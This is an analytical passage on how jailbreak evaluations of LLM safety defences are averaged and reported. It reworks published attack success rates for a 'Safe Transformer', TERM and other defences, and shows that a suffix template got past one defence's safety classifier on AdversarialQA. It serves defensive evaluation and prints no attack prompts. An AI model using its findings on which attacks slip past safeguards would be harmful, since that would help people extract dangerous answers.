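For the Safe Transformer, the question-weighted average is (500 × 6.45 + 200 × 0 + 550 × 0) / 1,250 = 2.6%. The same calculation gives 26.0% for the starting model and 17.5% for the SFT baseline. In the benchmark average, one DangerousQA question counts as much as 2.75 CatQA questions, but this hardly affects the averages here.

The weighting also does not affect which arm comes first, because the Safe Transformer had a lower mean ASR than the SFT baseline on every benchmark. The weighting does affect the size of the lead, which is 3.60 points on AdversarialQA, 14.25 on DangerousQA and 25.46 on CatQA. The reported gap of 14.44 points is close only to the DangerousQA result.

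Relative reductions vary even more. The 87% reduction against the SFT baseline is a reduction in the overall average. The reduction is (10.05 − 6.45) / 10.05 = 36% on AdversarialQA and 100% on each of the other two benchmarks. Averaging these three reductions gives 79% instead of 87%, because the published calculation gives more weight to benchmarks where the baseline had a higher attack success rate.

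The paper's abstract describes the Safe Transformer's ASR as "near-zero" and gives a range of 0–0.7%. That range fits DangerousQA and CatQA, where the highest value is 0.73%, for the version that uses the last token's logit, but not AdversarialQA, which has 40% of the questions and a mean ASR of 6.45%. Three of the four AdversarialQA values are above 3%.

### The suffix that gets through

On AdversarialQA, adding the suffix template to plain questions raised the Safe Transformer's ASR from 3.4% to 18.6%, more than three times the SFT baseline's rate with the same template. The template is not an especially strong attack against the other two models. It slightly lowered the ASR of both, from 33.2% to 29.6% for the starting model and from 6.4% to 5.8% for the SFT baseline. Of the 129 successful attacks on the Safe Transformer in the whole test, 93 used the suffix template on AdversarialQA.

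Feng and colleagues suggest that AdversarialQA differs from the prompts they used to train the classifier, and that the appended tokens shift the safety logit. The results imply that attacks usually need both conditions to succeed, since plain AdversarialQA questions seldom succeeded and the same suffix never worked on CatQA in this version.

The other figures allow a rough estimate of how often the classifier failed. When the safety bit is 1, the Safe Transformer behaves much like the starting model, which gave harmful answers to 29.6% of these prompts. If the prompts that got past the classifier were typical of the set, the classifier passed about 18.6/29.6 = 63% of the set. The same calculation for plain AdversarialQA questions gives 3.4/33.2 = 10%. A fixed suffix that was not designed against this model therefore seems to have defeated the classifier most of the time on one benchmark,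 and an attacker who searched for better suffixes could probably defeat it more often.

### The case for a single average

An average lets someone choosing among dozens of models rank them, which is hard to do from a table of twelve cells for each model. Fixing the formula in advance also stops authors from basing their headline on the most flattering cell. Here the average gives the right overall impression, since the Safe Transformer had the lowest ASR of the three arms in eleven of the twelve cells.

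Averages are also less noisy than extremes. If a model has a true ASR of 5% in each of twelve cells, and each cell is tested on 200 separate questions, its highest measured ASR will be about 7.5% on average by chance alone, while its mean across cells will stay close to 5%. The worst cell therefore tends to exaggerate a model's weakness, and the exaggeration grows with the number of cells.

An equal-weight average measures the success of an attacker who picks a benchmark and a template at random. The suffix on AdversarialQA then counts for one twelfth of the total. It would have to count for about 57% before the Safe Transformer's weighted ASR exceeded the SFT baseline's. That weight is far too high for a survey of typical misuse, but reasonable for an attacker who has discovered the suffix and wants answers to questions like those in AdversarialQA.

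Another option is to rank the arms in each cell and combine the ranks. This prevents a single benchmark with very high rates from dominating, but it counts the Safe Transformer's 3-point win on plain AdversarialQA questions the same as its 36-point win on CatQA with CoU. It would also hide the fact that the one loss was by 12.8 points.

### Averages that conceal a weak baseline

An average can also be misleading about the baseline. The benchmark averages for each template are:

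| Template | Starting model, ASR (%) | SFT baseline, ASR (%) | Safe Transformer, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| CoT | 39.8 | 23.7 | 1.3 |
| CoU | 12.8 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Suffix | 16.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Fine-tuning on helpful answers lowered the starting model's ASR by 7.54 points on average, but the effect varied by prompt. ASR fell by 16 to 17 points for plain and CoT prompts and by 8 for the suffix, while it rose by 11 for CoU. The CoU rate rose from 16.5% to 28.0% on DangerousQA and from 11.1% to 36.4% on CatQA, but fell on AdversarialQA.

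Feng and colleagues don't discuss this increase. Training only on helpful answers may have made the model more willing to continue any conversation helpfully, which would fit other experiments showing that helpful-only data can weaken refusals. CoU prompts account for 41% of the Safe Transformer's lead over the SFT baseline. If the baseline had kept the starting model's rate on CoU prompts, its overall ASR would have been 13.9% and the gap 11.7 points instead of 14.44.

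### Questions broken by at least one template

If an attacker tried all four templates on every question, the share of questions broken would be at least the ASR of the most successful template and at most the sum of the four ASRs. It would equal the sum only if no two templates broke the same question. The exact share cannot be calculated from the published rates because it depends on whether the templates succeed on the same questions.

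For the Safe Transformer on AdversarialQA, the lower limit is 18.6% and the upper limit is 3.4 + 3.8 + 0 + 18.6 = 25.8%. For the SFT baseline, the limits are 21.4% and 6.4 + 21.4 + 6.6 + 5.8 = 40.2%. These ranges overlap, so against an attacker who tries every attack, the Safe Transformer could be anywhere from 21.6 points better than the SFT baseline on this benchmark to 4.4 points worse.

If the templates succeeded independently of each other, the shares would be about 24% for the Safe Transformer and 35% for the baseline. But independence is unlikely, because a model that answers a question in one form probably tends to answer it in others. To settle the matter, Feng and colleagues would need to release the verdict for each question under each template. They must have had these verdicts to calculate the published rates, so releasing them would require no further experiments.

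The uncertainty matters less over all 1,250 questions. Between 93 and 129 questions (7.4% to 10.3%) broke the Safe Transformer under at least one template, compared with 363 to 865 (29.0% to 69.2%) for the SFT baseline. The Safe Transformer is clearly better over the whole test, and the comparison is in doubt only on AdversarialQA.

### How recent studies report their averages

Unweighted averages over attacks are still common. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal updates while it writes an answer. The paper uses the mean share of attacks blocked across seven attack types as its main measure and also reports the result for each type. The table below converts these shares to ASRs and compares TERM with AdaSteer, the strongest other defence on average, on Gemma-2-9B.

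| Attack | AdaSteer, ASR (%) | TERM, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, an amoral persona | 9 | 17 |
| AutoDAN, automatically written prompts | 5 | 16 |
| Cipher, encoded requests | 25 | 0 |
| GCG, an optimised string of characters | 14 | 8 |
| Jailbroken, a mixture of tricks | 14 | 13 |
| Multilingual, requests in other languages | 14 | 10 |
| ReNeLLM, rewritten and nested requests | 18 | 11 |
| Mean | 14.1 | 10.7 |

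TERM's lead of 3.4 points depends entirely on Cipher. Without that attack, the means are 12.3% for AdaSteer and 12.5% for TERM. Using either six or seven attacks would have been reasonable, but a reader who saw only the means could not tell how much the lead depended on one attack. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more robust. TERM's mean ASR on that model was 3.0% and AdaSteer's was 8.1%, and TERM stays ahead without Cipher, although AIM succeeded 11% of the time against TERM and never against AdaSteer.

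The average can also improve while several of its components get worse. When Dang and colleagues added TERM to Qwen3-14B, the mean share of attacks blocked rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but the share blocked fell by 3 to 6 points for AutoDAN, GCG and ReNeLLM.

*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models with 100 harmful prompts and 19 attack methods. Its heatmaps show the results for each pairing of model and attack, with averages along the edges. The overall ASR is 8% across ten settings, nine of which add a defence, and 12% in the setting without one. The strongest attack, a random search for effective prompts, had an ASR of 24% across all ten settings and 35% against undefended models.

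Some models in the heatmaps also have similar averages but different success rates for individual attacks. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE both average about 3%, but the random search worked 25% of the time on Phi-3.5-MoE and 0% on GPT-4o-mini. The most successful attack on GPT-4o-mini, which rewrites requests in the past tense, worked 16% of the time.

Reporting the spread alongside the average helps if readers know what the spread measures. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) uses 342 harmful prompts and reports each model's mean ASR with a standard deviation. Vicuna-7B and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same mean, 51% and 50%, but standard deviations of 23 and 8 points. Vicuna-7B's ASR ranges from 11% to 78% depending on the attack, and DeepSeek-R1's from 38% to 72%.

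These standard deviations measure how much ASR varies between attacks, not how precisely the mean is estimated. OpenAI's o1 had a mean ASR of 21% and a standard deviation of 20 points, but this doesn't mean its ASR is barely distinguishable from zero. For a single attack with a 21% success rate, the standard error due to using only 342 prompts is about 2 points.

Ranking models by their worst attack instead of their mean can reverse the order of two models. GPT-5 had a higher mean attack success rate than o1 (28% against 21%) but a lower maximum (61% against 73%). The 73% came from Morpheus, a multi-turn attack that Chen and colleagues developed themselves. Without it, o1's maximum would be 52%, and o1 would be lower on both measures. A worst-case ranking therefore depends heavily on which attacks are included, and adding one strong attack can change it more than adding ten weak ones.

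Mean attack success rates are comparable only when they cover the same attacks. Chen and colleagues used 19 attacks on models whose weights they could access and 15 on the others. Qwen-2.5-Instruct had a mean of 39% over 19 attacks, slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini's 38% over 15. On the 15 attacks used on both models, Qwen's mean was 37%, slightly better than GPT-4.1 mini's. Both differences are tiny, but the reversal could be larger if the additional attacks were much stronger or weaker than the rest.

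### How certain the rates are

None of the Safe Transformer's published rates has an error bar. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that researchers should quantify how precisely an evaluation can answer their question. The article's opening example compares two fictitious models on three tests, using a table with a separate column for the difference between them. That difference is usually the most important figure when comparing safety methods.

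Rates of zero need special care. The usual standard error of a proportion is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is zero when p is zero, as if 200 safe answers proved that no attack could ever succeed. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making 200 failures in a row implausible. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 200 attacks is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The general shortcut, known as the rule of three, is that zero successes in n attempts give an upper bound of about 3/n. For the 550 questions of CatQA, the bound is about 0.5%.

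None of the 800 DangerousQA attacks on the Safe Transformer succeeded, and applying the rule to all 800 would give a bound of 0.4%. But the attacks use only 200 questions, four times each, and four versions of a question are not independent evidence, so it is safer to count questions. Since no template succeeded on any of the 200, the 1.5% bound also applies to the share of such questions on which at least one of the four templates would succeed. The bound covers only new questions of the same kind under the same templates, and the AdversarialQA results show that we can infer little from it about other questions.

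Small rates above zero cause a similar problem. Two successes in 200 attacks give a rate of 1% and an ordinary 95% interval of 1% ± 1.4%, which includes impossible negative values. Under the reporting checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should avoid such error bars. They should also state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures.

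Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, never go below zero. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) gives one beside almost every ASR in its experiments on English question answering. The attacks are meant to make a model contradict a text it has been given, so the rates are not comparable with those for harmful requests, but the same reporting would suit either kind of test. Against Llama-3.1-8B, questions with a false premise succeeded 7.60% of the time (interval 6.82% to 8.46%), and questions that only demanded deep comprehension succeeded 3.85% of the time (3.30% to 4.49%).

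Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Each rate comes from 4,000 answers, but the eight attacking models wrote their questions about the same 500 passages. If each passage were equally difficult whichever attacker wrote the question, the effective sample size would be 500, and the interval for false premises would run from about 5.3% to 9.9%. The effective sample size is presumably between 500 and 4,000. Alotaibi and colleagues also report a significance test on 64,000 "paired observations". That number equals 500 passages × eight attackers × two target models × eight judges, so the test seems to count each answer eight times, once for every judge. The extremely small p-values therefore overstate the evidence, although the difference between the two kinds of question is so large that it is probably real.

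### Paired tests on the same questions

When two arms answer the same questions, the most informative cases are the questions on which they differ. McNemar's test uses only those. If b is the number of questions on which only the first arm fails and c the number on which only the second fails, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The published rates determine b − c but not b + c. With the suffix on AdversarialQA, the Safe Transformer failed on 93 questions and the SFT baseline on 29, so b − c is 64. The sum b + c is 64 if the baseline failed only on questions that the Safe Transformer also failed on, and 122 if the two never failed on the same question. The statistic is therefore between 34 and 64, so the Safe Transformer's disadvantage in this cell is clearly not due to chance.

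The overlap matters more for the choice between the Safe Transformer's two versions. On the same prompts, the last-token version failed on 102 questions and the averaging version on 93. Depending on the overlap, the statistic could be anywhere from 0.4 to 9, so the difference might be strong evidence for averaging the logits or almost none. Per-question results would settle this too.

The Safe Transformer's 3.60-point lead on AdversarialQA is an average over four templates for each of 500 questions. Its standard error is about 0.9 points if all 2,000 answers from each arm are independent. If the four answers to a question always agreed, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead would be only just significant. A researcher with the full results could avoid guessing how often the answers agree by averaging each question's four results in each arm, taking the difference between the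 arms, and calculating the standard error from the 500 differences.

### Variation between training runs

Testing a model on more questions does not show how the results would change if researchers trained it again. A new run starts from different random values in any added components and takes the examples in a different order, so the resulting model may refuse different requests. Feng and colleagues report one set of results for each arm. The standard deviation across runs can be very large in this kind of research. In the ASIDE experiments, it was 29.3 points over three runs for one standard model.

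Suppose the true ASR of a training method averages 6%, and individual runs vary around this with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one run on 500 questions adds a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the total error is √(3² + 1.1²) = 3.2 points. Using 5,000 questions would reduce the total only to 3.0. Training five models, testing each on the original 500 questions, and averaging the results would reduce it to 1.7 or less. Five runs are practical for a model with a billion parameters and a few thousand training examples, and both the baseline and the new method need them.

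The starting model is a fixed set of weights, so it needs no repeated training. If a researcher fine-tunes it five times with a mechanism and five times without, each arm should have five ASRs. The comparison should treat the runs, rather than the thousands of answers, as the independent repetitions of the training method.

### A model results table

The table below rearranges the published results to show the averages, the weakest template and the persistent attacker's success on each benchmark. Parentheses contain 95% Wilson intervals, which reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. These intervals are two-sided, so their upper limits for zero successes are slightly higher than those from the rule of three. Ranges without parentheses give the lowest and highest possible share of questions broken by at least one template, and per-question results would reduce each range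 to a single figure. The last two rows contain information that a complete report would add.

| Result | Starting model | SFT baseline | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, ASR (%) | 24.1 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Question-weighted average, ASR (%) | 26.0 | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| **AdversarialQA, 500 questions** | | | |
| Mean over templates (%) | 27.3 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Worst template (%) | CoT: 35.6 (31.5–39.9) | CoT: 21.4 (18.0–25.2) | Suffix: 18.6 (15.4–22.2) |
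| Broken by at least one template (%) | 35.6–100 | 21.4–40.2 | 18.6–25.8 |
| **DangerousQA, 200 questions** | | | |
| Mean over templates (%) | 17.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Worst template (%) | CoT: 33.5 (27.3–40.3) | CoU: 28.0 (22.2–34.6) | All: 0.0 (0.0–1.9) |
| Broken by at least one template (%) | 33.5–68.0 | 28.0–57.0 | 0.0 (0.0–1.9) |
| **CatQA, 550 questions** | | | |
| Mean over templates (%) | 28.1 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
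| Worst template (%) | CoT: 50.2 (46.0–54.3) | CoU: 36.4 (32.5–40.5) | All: 0.0 (0.0–0.7) |
| Broken by at least one template (%) | 50.2–100 | 36.4–100 | 0.0 (0.0–0.7) |
| **Further information** | | | |
| Standard deviation between training runs | Not applicable | Not published | Not published |
| Paired difference from the SFT baseline, with interval | Not published | – | Not published |
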